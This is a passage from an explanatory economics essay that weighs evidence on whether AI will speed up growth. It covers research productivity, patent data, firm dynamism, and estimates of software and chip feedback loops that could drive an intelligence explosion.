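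### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti's January draft, Dominic Coey objects that their model contains nothing specific to AI. He thinks the model is a very reasonable way to measure past automation. But he doubts it will change the minds of people who expect fast growth, because it gives little weight to what AI has learned to do in the past few years. The model's industry data end between 2017 and 2023.

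Earlier machines mostly did the job that engineers had designed them for, but a general AI system can pick up many new tasks with each version. The share of human work that machines take over each year could therefore jump in a way that one would not predict from the record since 1950.

Jones and Tonetti can point to the simulation based on computers, which they meant as the opposite extreme from business as usual. They expect reality to fall between the two. But even in that simulation, machines at first take over only about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, a rate that would halve the number of those tasks in about 17 years. People who expect AI to do most jobs by the early 2030s would say that this is too slow for an extreme case.

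The better defence is that technologies have often taken decades to change an industry after an impressive demonstration. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He also notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans.

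These examples show that the last few tasks in a job can take a long time to automate. They are weaker evidence about AI that can learn those tasks too. How fast growth rises will probably depend on physical work, which makes up most of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human. If factories could make robots as capable as an ordinary worker within a decade, people would no longer be the weak links. Energy, materials or factory space would limit growth instead, and σ between human and machine tasks would matter much less. If such robots take until the 2050s, the forecast of a slow rise looks about right.

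### Whether σ is really so low

Jones and Tonetti assume their value for σ, but some evidence supports it. In a review, Gechert and colleagues find an average estimate of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Other recent studies estimate it at 0.4 to 0.5, or 0.5 to 0.7. All of these estimates should be higher than σ, because they include the effect of firms shifting tasks to machines when wages rise, whereas σ is defined with the division of tasks held fixed.

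If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its owners should have earned a growing share of income as it became plentiful. Their share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, because computing power became cheaper faster than firms found new uses for it.

This is good evidence about computers that could do only certain things, but it's less clear that it applies to AI, because machines' share of income depends on how many tasks they do as well as on σ. In the model, better machines reduce that share when the set of automated tasks stays the same, and automating more tasks raises it. A sustained rise in the share of income going to computers and AI would therefore suggest that AI is taking over new tasks faster than it is lowering the cost of tasks it already does.

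### Whether the economy can avoid its weak links

The model contains a fixed set of tasks that people have always done in some form. Ploughing is one task, whether the farmer uses a hoe, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. They also tried a version in which new goods need new tasks, and report that it is much more complicated and gives many of the same predictions.

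That answers only part of the objection, because an economy can also drop a task. Email, for example, replaced many letters without anyone having to automate mail delivery. If one way of making something depends on scarce human work, firms have a reason to look for another way that doesn't. But people want some of the scarce things for their own sake. If nursing still needs nurses while manufactured goods become almost free, households will spend more of their income on nursing, and it will make up a larger share of GDP. New tasks could also hold growth back if only people can do them or if customers want people to do them.

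Coey suggests that firms will aim their research at bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same proportion, so firms cannot do this. This omission probably makes the model too pessimistic, though by less than it first appears. Fixing bottlenecks was just as profitable in 1960, so the historical automation rate already includes whatever firms achieved by targeting them. AI would change the forecast only if it made such research more successful than it used to be.

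Coey also questions the assumption that a machine either does a task or leaves it to a person. People often use AI as a partner, and a better partner could make them more productive at the tasks that hold the economy back. Jones and Tonetti would divide such a job into smaller tasks, some for the machine and some for the person. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. But if AI also makes people better at deciding, the model doesn't include that gain. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a judgement guided by the low historical figures. If AI raised that rate to 2 percent, growth would be about 1.5 points higher, and in the scenario where people always do 3 percent of tasks, it would end at 2 percent instead of 0.5.

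Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI instead of with the population. This would make less difference than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, and investment already adds more machines. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the model still reserves for people.

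The most serious omission is AI that improves AI. The model uses a β of 3 for all ideas, so a discovery about AI software is as hard to follow up as a discovery about corn. But Bloom and colleagues found a β of only 0.2 for chips, and Davidson and colleagues use 1 for software. In a model that kept these fields separate, machines could become much better within a few years, without the whole economy first having to grow to pay for more research. Weak links would still limit how much those machines raised output at first. Whether growth still rose slowly would then depend on whether AI that rapidly improves itself also rapidly learns to do the remaining human tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's historical data cannot be used to tell.

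## The view that ideas were never the constraint

Karthik Tadepalli argues in a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk that American researchers are as inventive as ever, but that markets have become worse at turning their inventions into growth. He points out that this can look like a fall in research productivity. If plant breeders kept producing better corn but farmers never heard about the new seeds or didn't want to risk planting them, yields would stagnate, and an economist who measured ideas by yields would conclude that research had become less productive.

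Forecasts that AI will offset falling research productivity, cause explosive growth or raise growth slowly all start from the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. If Tadepalli is right, those forecasts use the wrong value of β, and AI may speed up the search for ideas when a lack of ideas was never what limited growth.

### Counting patents instead of growth

The main evidence comes from Fort and colleagues, who count ideas separately from growth. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers outside farming between 1977 and 2021. In these data, inflation-adjusted research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, the puzzle Bloom and colleagues started with. Fort and colleagues then tested four possible meanings of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

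By the simplest measure, patents per dollar of research, research productivity had risen by the 2010s to about 1.5 times its level in the late 1970s. But among publicly traded companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied, the ratio ended lower than it began. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices. Dividing by wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make the increase larger, because graduate pay has risen faster than prices.

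Firms might be patenting more trivial inventions. To check, Fort and colleagues counted citations from other firms' patents. They also counted "breakthroughs" such as the telephone and frozen food, whose patents differ in text from earlier ones but resemble later ones. Citations and breakthroughs per research dollar also ended higher than they began, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell steeply.

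Patent data suggest that additional research has not become less effective, which a healthy average alone would not show. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent typically obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By 2012–2016, it obtained about 4.6 percent more. The elasticity of patents to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48 (0.51 in the paper's appendix). Returns still diminish, since doubling a firm's research spending brings only about 40 percent more patents.

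These estimates compare each firm with itself over time, but they don't prove that the research caused the patents. A firm that stumbles on a promising field may both spend more on research and patent more because of it. Fort and colleagues reply that such opportunities would have to get bigger over time to explain the rising elasticity, which would not suggest that ideas were running out.

Firms might also produce fewer patents than they used to for a given amount of research. Fort and colleagues looked for such a decline in 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and group of firms, and found a clear one in only two. This result is less favourable to them than two out of 18 sounds, because those two combinations are among the most direct. Both use the number of patents across all firms, one after accounting for research spending and the other after accounting for total payroll.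 Patent grants grew much more slowly than the rise in research spending alone would have predicted. Citations show no such shortfall, and breakthroughs show one only in the second half of the period.

Finally, patents don't seem to do less than they used to for the firms that own them. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster saw their sales per worker grow 1.2 points faster, on average. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. When Fort and colleagues include new and closing firms and account for changes in employment, the recent link is only about a sixth as strong. By this broader measure, the link fluctuates but doesn't weaken over the whole period.

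All four tests measure ideas by patents, but firms keep many inventions secret. If unpatented ideas matter more for growth and have become scarcer, the tests could miss that decline. The mix of firms that patent has also changed. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from 78 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, while the share going to software and service firms rose. Fort and colleagues' comparisons between firms in the same period remove changes that affected all firms equally, such as new patent office rules, but the simple count of patents per dollar doesn't.

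### Growth that patents don't explain

If research still produces patents and patents are still associated with growth, something else must have held growth back. Fort and colleagues divide the sales growth of patenting firms into the part that patents predict, the part that changes in employment predict, and the remainder. The figures are percentage points over five years, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

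| Period | Total sales growth | Patents | Employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The claim that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find is based on the ten years after 2007, when "everything else" reduced growth. But "everything else" was at its lowest in 1977–1982, so it has fallen only relative to the years in between. Its peak in 1987–1992 is also partly an artefact, because the Census Bureau began collecting data on finance firms in 1992.

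"Everything else" includes some of the effect of ideas. Fewer than 1 percent of firms patent anything, and most get their technology from others. A haulage company, for example, grows by using route-planning software that another firm invented. When a patenting firm benefits from another firm's ideas in the same way, the gain appears under "everything else". Fort and colleagues suspect that these spillovers have weakened, perhaps because leading firms have become better at stopping rivals from using their ideas. Firms with more than 10,000 workers produced 59 percent of breakthroughs in the 1990s, but their share has since returned to about 70 percent. The "everything else" column would also fall if new inventions had become less useful to other firms, which would be one way for ideas to get harder to find.

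A more basic problem is that research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, fell even if we count only the growth that patents predict. The patents column shows 7 points of predicted growth both between 1977 and 1992 and between 2002 and 2017, although firms did far more research in the later period.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results show that more research brings more patents, not that it makes patenting grow faster. They suggest that faster growth might not appear in their data because innovation is erratic, spillovers are hard to trace, and many firms now design products in the United States and make them abroad, where the data don't record the sales.

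Jones's equation helps to reconcile the two sides. In it, each unit of research yields ideas in proportion to A¹⁻ᵝ, where A is the level of technology, so the yield rises as technology advances whenever β is below 1. If every patent adds the same amount to technology, a rising number of patents per research dollar points to a β below 1, but not necessarily to a β of zero. If every patent instead adds a fixed percentage, even a constant number of patents per dollar implies a β of zero. In that case, the tripling of research should have tripled the growth rate of technology, and some other force must have cancelled the increase.

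### Whether better firms still pull ahead

An economy's productivity depends on how productive each firm is and on how many workers each one employs. Suppose one firm produces $100,000 per worker and another produces $200,000. If each employs half the workforce, the average is $150,000. If the more productive firm grows to employ three quarters, the average rises to $175,000, a gain of 17 percent without any new ideas. Economists use the term allocative efficiency for how well an economy distributes workers among firms.

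Employment growth at American firms now depends less on their productivity than it once did. *Leaving Money on the Table* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) found that in the 1990s, young high-tech manufacturers with productivity one standard deviation above their industry's average increased employment by 16 percentage points a year more than the average business. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, a working paper by Decker and colleagues (2018), estimates that after 2000 the response of young high-tech firms was about half of its 1990s peak in manufacturing and about two thirds of its peak across the economy.

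Decker and colleagues find that differences in productivity between firms have grown. This counts against a harmless explanation for why workers move between firms less often, which is that firms have become more alike. They calculate that productivity in high-tech manufacturing in 2010 would have been about 2 percent higher if the best firms had still expanded, and the worst shrunk, as readily as in the early 1980s. Their calculation starts from the firms as they were in 2009, so it covers only one year's loss. In the published version of the working paper, Decker and colleagues (2020) are more cautious and describe the evidence of a drag on the economy's productivity as "suggestive".

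Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary, objects that the years after 2000 include the financial crisis, which could have disrupted hiring for other reasons. That is a fair criticism of the later figures, but Decker and colleagues (2017), in *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown*, found a similar change before the crisis. Productivity growth slowed sharply between 1997–1999 and 2004–2006. The average surviving firm's productivity changed by about as much in both periods, but the gain from workers moving to better firms shrank.

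Tadepalli overstates the evidence in concluding that innovation inside firms held up while less productive firms gained market share. Shifts towards more productive firms still raised productivity in both periods, though by less in the later one. The average for surviving firms also weights every firm equally, and about 90 percent of firms have fewer than 20 workers, so small firms dominate it. Productivity growth did slow inside larger firms and among the fastest-improving firms, especially the largest of them. Decker and colleagues therefore say it is difficult to separate worse allocation from technological stagnation.

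The tests by Fort and colleagues also cast doubt on Tadepalli's claim that markets reward inventors less. If it were true, the link between a firm's patents and its growth should have weakened, but it didn't. Tadepalli cites a result from their 2025 draft that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen, but the 2026 version omits it. One finding in the newer version does support him. Patenting firms grew faster than other firms from 1987 to 2002, but by the 2010s they were growing more slowly. Fort and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to weaker employment growth and other changes that affected patenting firms in general.

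### Why laggards might not catch up

*What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2023) models industries in which a leading firm competes with a laggard. The leader has to keep innovating to stay ahead as long as the laggard can catch up by learning from its technology. If learning becomes harder, the gap widens, the laggard gives up and the leader has less need to innovate. According to Asterisk, the paper also considered taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm, but slower catching up accounted for almost all of the decline in competition and firm entry. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (Akcigit, Ates and Chikis, 2023) connects the problem with firms that hoard patents.

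Slower learning can't be the whole explanation either. Decker and colleagues note that it would increase the differences between firms, but wouldn't by itself stop productive firms from hiring. They suspect that hiring and downsizing have become more costly. Miranda (2025) reports that European firms have also become less responsive to their own productivity, but German data suggest that the cause is changes in firms' pricing power and production methods, not the cost of adjusting the workforce. A firm with more pricing power can take part of a productivity gain as profit instead of expanding, which could make it less responsive.

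Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, agree that ideas are not getting harder to find but blame almost the opposite market problem. Using Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimate that the return on an additional dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. Firms should have responded by investing more until the return fell back to the cost. Because interest rates and taxes on research had declined, they infer that research must be losing its commercial value faster. Consistent with this, they found that rivals' research had become a bigger threat. Nokia, for example, dropped its cheap smartphones when Apple and Google produced better ones.

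If a firm spends the same amount on research every year and 10 percent of its accumulated research becomes obsolete annually, its research stock will eventually be worth ten years of spending. If 30 percent becomes obsolete, the stock will be worth only about three years. Ando and colleagues argue that firms' research therefore contributes less to lasting productivity growth, even though each project achieves more. But when a better phone replaces Nokia's, the economy keeps the better phone. Obsolescence therefore better explains why a firm's gain from research may not last than why the whole economy has grown slowly.

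The two accounts are partly compatible. Ando and colleagues find that research raises output most at market leaders and in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, and less at small and young firms. Leaders may be making smaller rivals' technology obsolete before those rivals can catch up.

### Whether markets could hide so much progress

The size of the decline in research productivity makes it hard to treat markets as the main explanation. Even if worse markets caused the entire slowdown in TFP growth since the 1930s, they would not explain the 23-fold rise in research effort. If research productivity had never fallen, that rise would have made technology grow more than 20 times as fast as it did in the 1930s, and markets would have to be hiding that progress. No estimate of the damage from weaker competition comes close to an effect that large.

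The timing doesn't fit well either, because research in the chip industry kept getting less productive during the 1990s even as high-tech firms became more responsive. Transistors per chip are also a physical measure, so chip makers' failure to gain market share can't explain why each doubling took more researchers. Tadepalli's story about unsold seeds could apply to crop yields on farms, but he would need evidence that farmers had become much slower to adopt better seeds.

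Worse markets could plausibly explain part of the slowdown since about 2000, but they don't account for the longer decline in research productivity. Fort and colleagues do give good reasons to doubt that research productivity has fallen as steeply in recent decades as a β of 3.1 implies.

### What AI inventions would add

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this diagnosis to AI. The group is an American think tank that employs Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors. The paper points out that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 without a boom in productivity. The millions of AI "geniuses" that Dario Amodei envisions might not produce one either.

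Besides the slower spread of ideas, this group suggests that slow workforce growth has led to fewer new companies, and that large firms use political connections to protect themselves. Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone couldn't explain the loss of dynamism. The group accepts that AI could still raise growth in other ways, such as by making services cheaper to provide.

But the estimates by Fort and colleagues don't imply that additional inventions would be wasted. They calculate that the drag lowers every patenting firm's growth by the same amount, however many patents it obtains, and that additional patents are still associated with at least as much growth as before. If that continued, AI inventions would raise growth by as much as inventions usually do, but from a lower starting point. A drag of one percentage point a year would halve growth of 2 percent but matter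 little if AI had raised growth to 10 percent.

For AI research to raise growth only a little, something would have to limit how fast the economy can put new ideas to use. Firms might reorganise only slowly, or leading firms might keep most of their inventions to themselves. The amount of AI-written code has grown much faster than the number of finished products, which may be an early example of such a limit.

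Even slow adoption usually delays growth instead of preventing it. Suppose firms come to take 20 years instead of 10 to adopt each new technology. Once the change is complete, productivity grows as fast as technology does but stays ten years further behind. An economy loses more from this extra delay if AI speeds up research. The delay leaves productivity about 10 percent lower than it would otherwise be when technology improves by 1 percent a year, and about 60 percent lower when it improves by 10 percent a year. In the faster case, the first decade of rapid invention might look disappointing.

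The same evidence weakens the case that AI will only offset falling research productivity, because that case requires research to be getting harder quite fast. If β is 0.5 and duplication is ignored, 1 percent annual growth in the number of human researchers can sustain 2 percent TFP growth. AI would then have nothing to offset, so anything it contributed would raise growth above the historical rate. If β is below 1, fully automated research would also make growth explosive in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

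The low elasticity of patents to research makes both conclusions less certain. If the elasticity were 0.48 across the whole economy, a tenfold increase in research would at first produce only about three times as many new ideas. Human researchers could sustain TFP growth of about 1 percent instead of 2, and β would have to be below 0.48 for automated research alone to cause an explosion. But the 0.48 estimate is for individual firms, so it leaves out both how one firm's ideas help other inventors and how firms duplicate each other's work.

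AI could also change how well markets spread ideas. A model that any company can rent may give lagging firms access to expertise that used to stay inside the leading ones. Fort and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude as a technology that can raise productivity in many industries at once. But if only the largest firms can afford large-scale automated research, their rivals may fall further behind. Bessen and Wang had earlier found that firms cut their own research when competitors do more, so some of the new AI research could replace work that smaller firms would otherwise have done.

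## How quickly AI research itself gets harder

The case for explosive growth depends largely on how quickly research gets harder (β) in the two fields that improve AI, software and computer chips. The estimate for chips, 0.2, comes from four decades of data and is well below 1, the value at which fully automated research only just keeps pace with its own rising difficulty. Estimates for software fall on both sides of 1.

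Researchers who study software usually report r, which is λ divided by β. It measures how many times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Without duplication, r is 1/β. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 1.5, doubling total research makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.7, the software becomes only 1.6 times as efficient, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

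### Measuring progress with a chess program

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho study Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They measure how much less computing power each new version needs to play as well as an older one. A version that needs a tenth as much counts as ten times as efficient.

Estimates of how quickly AI research gets harder depend on how progress is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess programs have improved by a roughly constant number of points a year on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chess research therefore seems to get harder much faster when progress is measured in Elo points than when it is measured by those odds. The computing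 power a program needs is a better measure for this purpose, because if a program needs half as much, twice as many copies can run on the same hardware.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works well when both grow steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency fluctuated and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore extend Jones's equation to allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, and look for the values of λ and β that best fit the history.

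Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the published results. It gives an r of 0.83 for chess (range 0.53 to 1.12), meaning that each doubling of total research made the chess program about 1.8 times as efficient, slightly less than a self-sustaining loop would need.

Even good data on efficiency may not show how quickly AI research gets harder. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no model using a measure of research effort fits the history significantly better than one in which effort has no effect. More research presumably helps, but the data are often too noisy to show even that.

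### Estimates for AI software

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI applied Jones's equation to AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort first by the number of published papers, then by OpenAI's staff and computing power. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also lists Epoch AI's estimates for two other kinds of software. The table converts each r into a β by ignoring duplication.

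| Software | Central r | Range of r | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | 0.9 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | – | 0.3 |
| Computer vision, by papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 |
| Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| Language models, by OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | – | 1.0 |

The estimates based on papers imply that AI research gets harder more slowly than chess programming does. The OpenAI figure, calculated here from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, is almost exactly at the threshold. Davidson and colleagues' choice of β = 1 for software is therefore reasonable.

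### Separating people, computing power and progress

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. On these estimates, r is 1.3 if only people count as research effort and 0.85 if only computing power does. The table's figure of 0.96 comes from giving computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending.

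Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates would fall by two thirds, to below 1, if automated researchers had only a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

It's also unclear whose research to include. Language models use residual connections, which were inspired by work on computer vision, and OpenAI's researchers learn from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But outside ideas may be less useful to the leading companies, because nobody has tested them on very large models.

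AI now contributes to the research effort too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates that leave out AI's contribution probably understate the recent growth in research effort and overstate r. For their own estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency have each tripled every year, which gives an r of 1.

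That assumption has a large effect on their conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. They estimate that software has to become about 15 percent more efficient for a model to gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, research effort must also rise by 15 percent per point to keep progress from slowing, so they use 15 percent as their threshold. If r were 1.89, as in the table, the threshold would be only about 8 percent, just below the 9 percent they estimate AI has been adding. The acceleration could already have begun or still be some way off, depending on which published value of r is right.

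Efficiency is no easier to measure than effort. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement in AI that growth in computing power doesn't explain, as economists do with TFP. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency grows three-fold to ten-fold a year, though these don't all cover the same parts of the training process. Ho and Whitfill also have to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, even though reasoning models may have sped up its growth.

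The most serious difficulty is that many improvements work only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale produced a 2,700-fold gain, while all other changes produced only a 2.6-fold gain. Developers might have gained very little from most of these discoveries if they had not been enlarging their training runs.

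That would hinder a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because their budgets were growing, and that with fixed budgets they might have found other improvements. Past data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would provide better evidence than fitting the old data again.

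### More AI researchers or better ones

All these estimates treat better AI as equivalent to more AI. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the estimates count that as twice as much research. Tadepalli objects that by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

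His model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do, so raising it is like hiring more automated researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

AI progress can keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets more and more automated researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same automated researchers spread themselves over more tasks, and their number never grows. Each of these returns must therefore be greater than 1:

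**efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort**

**capability return = annual rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)**

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. When one task can replace another more easily, AI doesn't have to take over human tasks as quickly.

He estimates an efficiency return (the same quantity as r) of 1.07, just above the threshold, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

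Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50 percent success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software rather than larger training runs. He uses the time people took on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

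The 60 percent figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, AI takes over only 30 percent of the remaining work with each doubling. Even then, the capability return would be about 1.4 if his other values stayed the same. The estimate would fail if research projects that last for months don't follow the pattern of tasks that take a day.

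The efficiency return is more sensitive to the choice of estimates. Tadepalli averages four, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running AI models and a sixth each to three studies of training. In one of those studies, Gundlach and colleagues found a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, excluding all gains that depend on scale. Without that estimate, the return would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26. If it were the only correct estimate, the return would be about 0.1 and the software loop would have no chance of sustaining itself.

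Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded 1. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. He warns that the 49 percent is not a probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Some of the data also cover different periods.

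His model leaves out experiments and the case where AI does all the research. If an AI has better judgement than any human researcher, the model treats that only as greater efficiency, even though exceptional judgement is what distinguishes Radford from a crowd of students. So the model only partly solves the problem he starts with.

### How quickly the loop can turn

Continuous equations such as Jones's assume that better AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers first have to train and test the new model. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time each cycle of improvement takes, and shows that AI can become infinitely capable in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

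He illustrates this with an old argument by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. If each doubling halves the time they need for the next one, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But if chip makers need at least three months to produce a new generation, speed cannot become infinite, however large each improvement is.

Even with a minimum generation time, AI could improve very fast. If every round took a month and doubled efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient each year, but its growth rate would stop rising. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the loop, continue at a fast constant rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. So even if Davidson and colleagues' β is right, the date on which their simulated economy reaches infinity is a poor guide to when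 real progress would peak.

A measured r above 1 is also weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems. Whether a process reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a few years can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. The unit of measurement can mislead too. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model did every task of the kind METR tests with perfect reliability, even if the model still could not learn on the job or come up with an original idea.

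Rapid progress would still be disruptive without an explosion. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into every year.

### Whether the chip estimate still holds

A β of 0.2 for chips corresponds to an r of 5, so β could rise fivefold before fully automated chip research stopped sustaining its own acceleration. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also start from an r of about 5, using computing power per dollar instead of transistors per chip. They reduce it to 3 because they assume human thought is only 60 percent of the inputs to chip research. They then double it to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and again by an unstated amount because chips are approaching physical limits. The result is still "comfortably above 1",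 but most of these adjustments are rough guesses.

The historical data end in 2014, so they don't show how close those limits are. They are also a poor guide to the effect of a sudden increase in research. Effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, and AI might produce a similar rise in a year or two. Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, which is the same for a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2 as for a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1. A tenfold rise in effort eventually brings the same improvement with either pair, but at first it speeds up progress tenfold with the first pair and only about threefold with the second. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong duplication of research effort, which favours the slower response.

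Some steps may take a long time. Ord estimates, for example, that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. The chip estimate is probably good enough to show that the loop is strong, but not to predict how many years it would take.

### The odds for each loop

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip production loop, robots build the factories that make more chips. They assume that AI already does all the work when each loop starts.

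| Feedback loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three together | about 90% |

Chip production gets the highest figure because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That alone gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although better technology has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

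These percentages are judgements, not calculations from data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their paper a rough research note and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Their 50 percent for software is close to Tadepalli's 49 percent, but the two figures don't confirm each other, because theirs is a judgement about fully automated research and Tadepalli's is a share of simulations in which people always do some of the work.

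### What this means for the rest of the economy

Even a self-sustaining loop of software improvements would eventually reach a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, once AI has automated AI research, software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient.

At the lower figure, the same chips would do a million times as much AI work. The gain in another field would then depend on that field's own β and on how much of its research AI can do. The next table shows the eventual improvement in technology, using the constant-share assumption behind Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds.

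| β of the field | If AI does all the research | If AI does a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000-fold | 4-fold |
| 3.1, the whole economy | 86-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 7.2, corn | 7-fold | 1.2-fold |

A β of about 3 doesn't by itself rule out fast growth. If AI did all the research, a million-fold improvement in software would raise TFP 86-fold, equal to about 450 years of growth at 1 percent a year. The same improvement would be worth about 45 years of growth at that rate if AI did only a tenth of the research. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work.

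A low β for AI software doesn't show what share of research AI can do in medicine, energy or construction. Ord observes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks AI may stop improving at tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power. Doctors need years to find out whether a drug prolongs life, and a new type of power station has to be built before it can produce any power. AI software could therefore improve a million-fold while TFP in these fields kept growing at close to its usual rate.

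## How far the slow steps of research limit the gains

A company that used AI to design a medicine in an afternoon would still have to wait years for clinical trial results. Researchers also build instruments, run experiments on scarce equipment and decide which questions to ask. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others.

The arithmetic is simplest when the steps follow one another. If AI does half the work in no time at all, the other half takes as long as before, so research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work in no time, research goes ten times as fast:

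**gain in speed = 1 ÷ share of the work that stays slow**

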